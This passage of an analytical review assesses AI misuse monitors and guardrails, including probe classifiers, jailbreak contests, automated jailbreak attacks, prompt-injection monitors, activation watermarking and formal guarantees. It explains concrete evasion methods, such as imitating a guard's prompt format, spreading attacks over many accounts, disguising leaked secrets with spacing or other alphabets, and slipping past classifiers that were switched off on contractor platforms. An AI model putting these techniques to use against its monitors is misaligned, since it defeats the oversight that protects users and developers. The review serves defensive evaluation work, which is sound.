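The last design in the table replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

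A probe that scores an answer as it is generated is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer often opens with sentences that could also open a harmless one. If training gave every token equal weight, the probe would learn to score such openings as partly harmful. The researchers made two changes to prevent this.

They averaged the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. They also weighted each position t in the training loss by

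wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. Positions where the probe is confident of harm get nearly all the weight, so it isn't penalised for giving a harmless opening a low score. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily, which makes sense for a monitor that cuts off the answer at the first flag.

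When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination did better than either part on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, partly because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. But the attackers in those exchanges had never faced this probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also describes a model's internal representations as much harder to manipulate than its output. Testing on old exchanges can't support that claim, and Aremu and colleagues' successful attack on a different probe is a reason to doubt it.

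Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, and the probe sent about 5.5% on to the classifier. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to compute and describes its refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38% in 2025. The exchange classifier and the cascade had already brought refusals below 0.04%, so the production system's advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

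In about 1,736 hours of human testing, participants found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, which they found after 30 hours of work. That is 0.0051 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate of the four systems. Because the rate is based on a single event, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.0001 to 0.028, and includes the rate of the oldest design.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds, even leaving aside the experts who beat the cascade. Participants in the public demonstration found one in about 3,700 hours. If the production system had been exactly as easy to break as that one, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would have been

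exp(−1736 / 3700) ≈ 0.63

This comparison treats an hour in one contest as equal to an hour in the other, which is crude because the people, questions and rewards all differed. But it shows that the test was too short to distinguish the new system from one with a known universal jailbreak. At most, the test established that a usable monitor, with few refusals and little extra compute, could withstand a contest of this size.

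### Attacks by programs

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* presented an automated attack that beat the deployed classifiers with no feedback except whether they flagged each query. The attack took about 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as all participants combined sent in the contest on the production system, so the contest provided little evidence about attackers who can send that many. An operator who watches for accounts with many flags might well notice such an attacker, but neither the contest nor the demonstration tested that defence.

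In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic says it had learned of no *publicly known* universal jailbreak for its classifiers since May 2025, which is a weaker claim than that none exists. Public jailbreaks matter because the attackers Anthropic worries about most would copy a method instead of inventing one. The evidence comes from a standing bounty of up to $45,000 per universal jailbreak, with more than 100 active participants a month, and from contractors who search online forums and black markets. Anthropic concedes that when the contractors find nothing in private forums, they may have failed to get into the right ones.

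Bounty participants and outside testers had privately found jailbreaks during that time, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. For a claim about what is publicly available, how long it takes to fix a jailbreak matters as much as how long it takes to find one, because somebody could leak any jailbreak that remains unfixed. Contests that freeze the monitor don't measure how long fixes take.

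By October 2026 an automated attacker had outperformed human bounty hunters. Anthropic reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it built the attacker and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biology classifiers between April and September. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers, the program beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

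A figure such as 1,736 hours of human effort used to be a reasonable measure of how hard a system was to break, but it now mainly describes attackers who don't have a good automated tool. The announcement omits the program's query budget and whether it could see the classifiers' scores, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of its lead a real attacker could reproduce. The announcement also compares results question by question and doesn't report how many of the attacks were universal.

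The same program could solve the problem that has made these tests hard to compare. Running it with the same questions and budget on each new version would show whether the classifiers are improving. Anthropic has run it on three generations but has so far published only the comparison with people, and it plans to publish a fuller account.

### Newer classifiers and the gaps around them

Anthropic has since built similar classifiers for cyberattacks, which are harder to identify because so much legitimate security work resembles an attack. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company accepts that this blocks many harmless uses it would prefer to allow. Because Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, a test result, such as the one from Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing on Fable 5.1, applies only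 to the margin in force at the time, and anyone who narrows it to please customers needs to test the classifiers again.

Another layer looks for misuse after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation it has just held. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another monitor, so an attack that evaded both would not lower them. A jailbreak that changed how the model judged the request might also affect its assessment. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, which is better evidence of its value than the percentages.

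The most serious known failure of the biology classifiers was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and chat with Anthropic's models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Around 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could have stopped even low-skilled attackers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there were no flags to review.

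Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the people on these platforms had written. According to Constantin, it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, so the harm may have been small. But for eleven months an attacker could have avoided the classifiers by getting hired, which Anthropic thinks would probably have been possible.

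Bounty participants could not have found this gap, because the classifiers were running on the version of the service they attacked. The company's routine checks also missed it for most of that time. In February 2026, Anthropic described how it regularly sends the same test prompts through its own service and those of two cloud providers to confirm that all three block the same content. The checks it described did not include the contractor platforms. An evaluator can look for such gaps with fairly little effort by listing every route to the model and sending, through each one, a request that the monitor should certainly block.

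## Which ways of hardening a monitor hold up

Judging whole exchanges probably made Anthropic's classifiers harder to beat, but experts still beat them. Other developers have trained monitors against an automated attacker, added secret keys, watched traffic for signs of an attack in progress, or replaced the monitor's judgement with fixed rules. Fixed rules have the best results so far, but they cover only some kinds of harm and were tested against weaker attacks than those that broke the filters.

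### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a small monitor for web-browsing agents that reads a page's code and a screenshot of it. They fine-tuned it first on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless, and then on injections aimed at the monitor itself.

In the last stage of training, Gemini 3 Flash wrote new injections against the current version of WARD. It had up to five tries per case and could read the monitor's reasoning and a record of what had worked before on the same site. A validator discarded attempts that weren't realistic attacks. The remaining successful attacks became training data for the next version, and the cycle ran three times.

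The researchers then tested WARD against the same attacker on websites it hadn't seen, allowing the attacker ten tries instead of five. The attacker succeeded in 3.1% to 5.6% of cases, so the training carried over to new sites. The result is weaker evidence that WARD can resist new attackers, because it was trained against this one.

A second test used a different attacker, GPT-5.1, and different tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents. The attacker kept a pool of ten candidates and rewrote the best for up to five generations. Across 1,700 cases it succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD, compared with 92% against PromptGuard and 46% against Data Sentinel. This is the better of the two tests, because the results against the other monitors show that the attack works. But Cao and colleagues report only attack success for it, and a monitor could score well on that measure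 by flagging most unfamiliar text. WARD may have done so, since it had been trained on web pages, not plain documents.

WARD raises few false alarms on ordinary web pages. It flagged 0.2% to 0.35% of the steps that agents took on 802 harmless tasks, and lowered their task success rate by less than half a percentage point.

Both tests gave the attacker far fewer than the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed. Cao and colleagues have published WARD's weights, so a real attacker could download them and try thousands of injections in private. Cao and colleagues consider attacks that use gradients to alter a page's pixels impractical, and they don't claim that WARD stops them.

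### What a longer search does to a trained monitor

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) shows how much a larger budget can matter. Many monitors receive a prompt that contains a safety question followed by the text to judge. An attacker can add lines that imitate this format and supply a harmless passage, and the monitor then tends to judge that passage instead of the harmful request. Kanwat tested five monitors and found for each a version of this attack that got at least 93% of normally flagged requests past it.

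The remedy was to train the monitor to score a text at least as high as its worst part:

target(c) = max(f₀(c), max f₀(s))

where f₀ is the original monitor's score, c is the whole text and s is each part of it. If the harmful request alone scores 0.98 and the harmless passage 0.01, the monitor learns to give the combination at least 0.98.

Kanwat reserved some kinds of imitation, and some of the harmless passages and safety questions, for testing. On these, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. The monitor raised no more false alarms on ordinary text than it had before training. On their own, these results would suggest that the training worked.

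Kanwat then attacked the trained monitor with full knowledge of the defence. One version also had boundary tokens, which are reserved markers that an attacker can't type, placed around the text. The table shows how many of 50 normally flagged requests got past each version.

| Attack | Original monitor | Trained monitor | Trained, with boundary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant on a list of 654 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
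| Search guided by the monitor's score, 300 tries | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| The same search, adding only harmless text | 35 | 26 | Not run |

A gradient attack, run on 20 of the requests, also got all 20 past the trained monitor without boundary tokens.

Most of the winning attacks put the imitation before the harmful request. Only 162 of 10,000 attacks in the training data did so, and more examples of that kind would probably help. The attacks in the last row of the table are harder to defend against because they used no imitation, only ordinary text that the search found would lower the score. Training helped a great deal against attackers who try once, cutting the rate at which such text beat the monitor from 28% to 6%. It helped much less against attackers who persist, with the rate for the best of 300 tries falling from 70% to 52%.

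This attacker was strong, with access to the monitor's weights and score, and Kanwat counted a success whenever the monitor let the request through, whether or not a model would have answered it. Still, the gap between 4 and 47 is a good reason to doubt any trained monitor that has been tested only against a fixed list of attacks or a handful of tries. WARD may do better because its training attacks were more varied, but ten tries are too few to tell. A developer with an attacker as strong as OpenAI's GPT-Red could train against much harder attacks, but would still need a different attacker for the final test.

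### A secret key inside the model

MELON and Data Sentinel failed because an attacker could beat them without learning their secrets. Activation watermarking, the method that Aremu and colleagues propose, puts the secret into the decision itself. It works in four steps:

1. The provider uses a secret key to draw a random direction w in the space of the model's activations.
2. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards w when it writes a harmful answer and away from w when it writes a harmless one.
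3. For each token t of a new answer, the provider measures how closely the activations hₜ line up with w, using the cosine cₜ = (hₜ · w) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖w‖), which runs from −1 to 1.
4. The provider averages these values, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

In step 2, training minimises the sum over tokens of

KLₜ − λaₜcₜ for harmful answers, and KLₜ + λaₜcₜ for harmless ones

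where KLₜ measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original model's, λ sets the strength of the watermark, and aₜ rises from 0 to 1 over the answer because harm tends to become more explicit towards the end. The drift was small. The watermarked model lost at most 2.2 percentage points on seven standard benchmarks.

An ordinary probe is trained to detect a direction that already exists in the model, so an attacker who trains a second probe finds nearly the same direction. If the provider's key is a random direction instead, an attacker who practises on their own random key should learn little about it, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

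Aremu and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Monitor | Attack that ignores the monitor | Attack tuned on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

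The paper's main claim is that watermarking more than halves the evasion rate, from at least 79% to 37%. But an attacker would ignore the monitor if that worked better, so the higher figure in each row of the table is the relevant one. By that measure, watermarking is still the best method, but the monitor misses 68% of harmful answers, compared with 88% to 93% for the other methods.

Aremu and colleagues explain the drop from 68% to 37% by saying that evading one key doesn't help against another. This explains why tuning didn't help, but not why it made the attack so much worse. Perhaps tuning fitted the attack to quirks of the wrong key. The researchers also tried a stronger attack, in which each candidate had to evade four substitute keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates did, and six of those also evaded a fifth key. That sample is too small to show whether using more substitute keys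 helps.

If the key leaks, the protection is gone. Prompts chosen to evade a given key evade it 100% of the time, because that is how they were selected. The provider can draw a new key but has to fine-tune the model again to use it. Fine-tuning took about four hours on one graphics card for a model with seven billion parameters, and would take far more computation for a frontier model. A thief who took the weights but not the key could probably recover the direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless answers, since training separates the two sets of activations along that direction.

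The experiments also assume that the provider records flags silently. If the service blocks flagged answers, the attacker can see which answers were flagged and practise against the real key. The attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers needed no more feedback than whether an answer was blocked. Activation watermarking is therefore a promising way to find misuse after the fact, but nobody has yet shown that it can safely be used to block answers.

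### Watching accounts and batches of traffic

An attacker usually fails many times before finding a prompt that gets past a live monitor, and each failure may raise a flag. A provider that counts flags per account can catch the attacker during these attempts, even if the monitor would miss the final prompt.

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and an ordinary user sends 100 messages a day. If false alarms were independent, the chance of five or more in a day would be about one in 13 million. An attacker who is flagged on every second try would reach five after about ten tries. But false alarms cluster, because a virologist or a security engineer may trip the same monitor every day. The provider therefore needs a person to review these accounts before banning them, or a separate arrangement for known professionals.

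An attacker can respond by using more accounts. If half the tries draw flags and the provider acts on the fifth flag, each account allows about eight tries. At that rate, the attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which took about 660,000 queries, would need more than 80,000 accounts. A search of 300 tries, like Kanwat's, would need only about 38, which would hardly stop an attacker. Counting flags therefore works best when the monitor already takes many tries to beat. It does nothing against someone who practises on a downloaded copy, and little against prompt injection, where the flags count against the victim's account.

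Looking at many accounts together can help with the first problem, because a search tends to produce many similar messages. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Sangfor that looks for patterns across the traffic its monitor has screened. The system measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples and keeps the unusual ones. When at least 30 of these form a cluster, a security team reviews them. If the team confirms a new kind of harm, language models write training data for it and the system retrains the monitor.

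An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. Faster updates reduce the damage a jailbreak can do by shortening the time it works.

Speed alone does not make the defence robust. An attacker who knew the rule could stay under 30 conversations or vary their subjects. The clustering is also meant to find new subjects, but Ming and colleagues rely on people to find new jailbreak techniques because they consider automatic detection unreliable. To test such a defence, an evaluator would have to leave the bans and updates on, give the attacker a fixed number of accounts, and report how many the attack used up.

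### Fixed rules for an agent's actions

A rule outside the model limits what the agent can do, whatever the agent has read, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. An ordinary program does the checking, so the wording of an attack can't change the result of a check. But a language model writes the list and may extend it as the agent works, and an attacker can fool that model.

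Narisetty and colleagues targeted this weak point. They wrote an injection that described the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already approved, hoping the policy-writing model would permit it. The table shows the attack success rates behind the averages given earlier.

| Application | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
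| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on Slack, probably because the milder wording meant for the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker who picked the better attack for each application would average 4.8%, so 2.6% underestimates the risk. The workspace tasks don't test Progent, because the agent read the injections there but ignored them, since most of its tasks only involved looking something up.

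The test relied on a single hand-written template and used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent's developers tried several adaptive attacks with the stronger GPT-4o writing the policy and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. The two teams' similar results are encouraging, but both had some interest in the outcome, because Progent's developers were testing their own system and Narisetty and colleagues' company builds tools on the same principle. The strongest evidence that rules of this kind withstand adaptive attacks comes from AutoDojo, where the success rate of an automated search against CaMeL stayed below 2%. However, the agent also finished far fewer of its tasks under CaMeL.

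Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can't stop an attack that stays within the permitted actions. If the email agent in the earlier example may write to any customer, a rule about tools won't stop it from sending the sales figure to an attacker who is a customer. A stricter rule could forbid all outside addresses, but it would make the agent much less useful.

Some tasks also require the agent to act on text from strangers. For example, a user may ask the agent to add any meeting requests that arrive by email to a calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each action, but people who see many approval prompts soon approve them without reading.

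Rules about actions offer no protection when the harm is in the text itself. A poisoned document could make the agent give its user a false summary without any forbidden tool call. Most jailbreaks also get around such rules, because the harm is in the model's answer. Information can also leak indirectly. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in its own system, one of which uses errors that an attacker can trigger.

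### An output filter with no recorded leaks

A rule can check text when the developer knows exactly which text must not get out. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets, including a database access code, in a chatbot's instructions. An automated attacker then sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, rewriting its best ones each time.

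Five defences that relied on instructions to the model or on screening the input gave way after 39 to 277 rounds. None had collapsed in the first 25, so a short test would have made them all look fairly safe. The exception was an ordinary program that blocked any reply containing a piece of the chatbot's instructions. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, alone or combined with the other defences. (They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

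This result is nearly useless as a measure of security because of how it was scored, although it sounds like the best of any monitor so far. The filter blocked replies that repeated any piece of the instructions word for word, and the scoring program also looked only for exact matches of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. If the model had disguised a leak, for example by putting spaces between the letters of a code or writing it in another alphabet, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak.

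The attacker also used this score to choose which prompts to improve. With the filter on, every attempt scored zero, so the score couldn't guide the search towards disguised leaks, and the 15,000 attacks were closer to unguided guesses.

Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded leaks. A fairer test would ask the attacker to state the secret at the end and count the attack as a success if the answer was right, however the secret got out. The researchers also advise developers to keep secrets out of prompts, which is better protection than any filter. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells this kind of testing and recommends its own product in the paper.

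Even a perfect version of this filter would protect only strings that someone can list in advance, such as passwords and account numbers, and nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

### What theory rules out

Vassilev (2026) proved in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result as showing that conventional security models can never make AI completely secure against attack.

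The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev treats guardrails as a similar set of rules for telling bad prompts from good ones, and concludes that some bad prompt will always get past them. The argument assumes that the rules are finite and that there are endless ways to word a harmful request.

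*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a related argument about a guardrail that decides whether each program an agent writes may run. It calls the guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. A guardrail that was both could determine whether any program was dangerous. Computer scientists have long known that no procedure can decide such questions about program behavior in general, so no guardrail can be both sound and complete.

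The theorem doesn't limit how rare a monitor's errors can be. A guardrail can be sound by blocking everything or complete by blocking nothing. Every real monitor falls between these extremes and makes both kinds of error, but a monitor that missed one attack in a trillion would still be consistent with the theorem.

Vassilev's proof also doesn't establish how hard it is to find the successful prompt. Every locked account can be opened with the right password, but a long random password is still good protection because guessing it would take too long. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that the proof gives attackers no method for finding new exploits. Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for attacks, fix them as they turn up, limit the damage when one succeeds, and aim to reach the point where a new exploit requires more resources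 than attackers have.

The proof is a good reason to reject any product sold as unbreakable. But it doesn't show whether a monitor takes ten minutes or ten weeks to break, so buyers can only compare monitors on that by testing them.

### An attempt at formal guarantees

A mathematical guarantee could still cover part of the problem. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier flags every input in a defined region, including inputs nobody has tested.

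They looked only at the classifier's last layer, which turns a list of d activations x into a score σ(w·x + b). They ran 10,000 toxic texts through the classifier, recorded the activations, and drew a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each dimension. The lowest possible value before the squeezing function σ is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Computing z_min takes one pass through the d dimensions, whereas checking a whole language model would be far too slow. For example, a two-dimensional classifier might have weights 2 and −1, b = 0, and a box from 0.5 to 1.5 in the first dimension and 0 to 2 in the second. The lowest-scoring point gives z_min = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −1 and a score of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses that point.

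Every box that Kezins and colleagues drew had a hole, for all three classifiers they trained. A hole might be harmless if no real text could produce those activations, and the method can't turn a point back into text. But some of the original toxic texts scored as low as 0.002. A box around a text that the classifier misses must have a hole, so running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same failure.

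The paper also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. This was 90% for a classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one built on BERT. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test, so the 80% suggests that the test may have missed a weakness, if the fitted distribution is a good one. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but according to the paper's accuracy figures, the lower threshold also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

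These percentages describe toxic texts drawn at random, but an attacker would look for the ones the classifier misses. A deeper problem is that the approach covers only inputs whose activations resemble those of known toxic texts, while a good disguise makes the activations look like something else. Kezins and colleagues note that they did not verify anything about the layers that produce the activations, where such a disguise would take effect.
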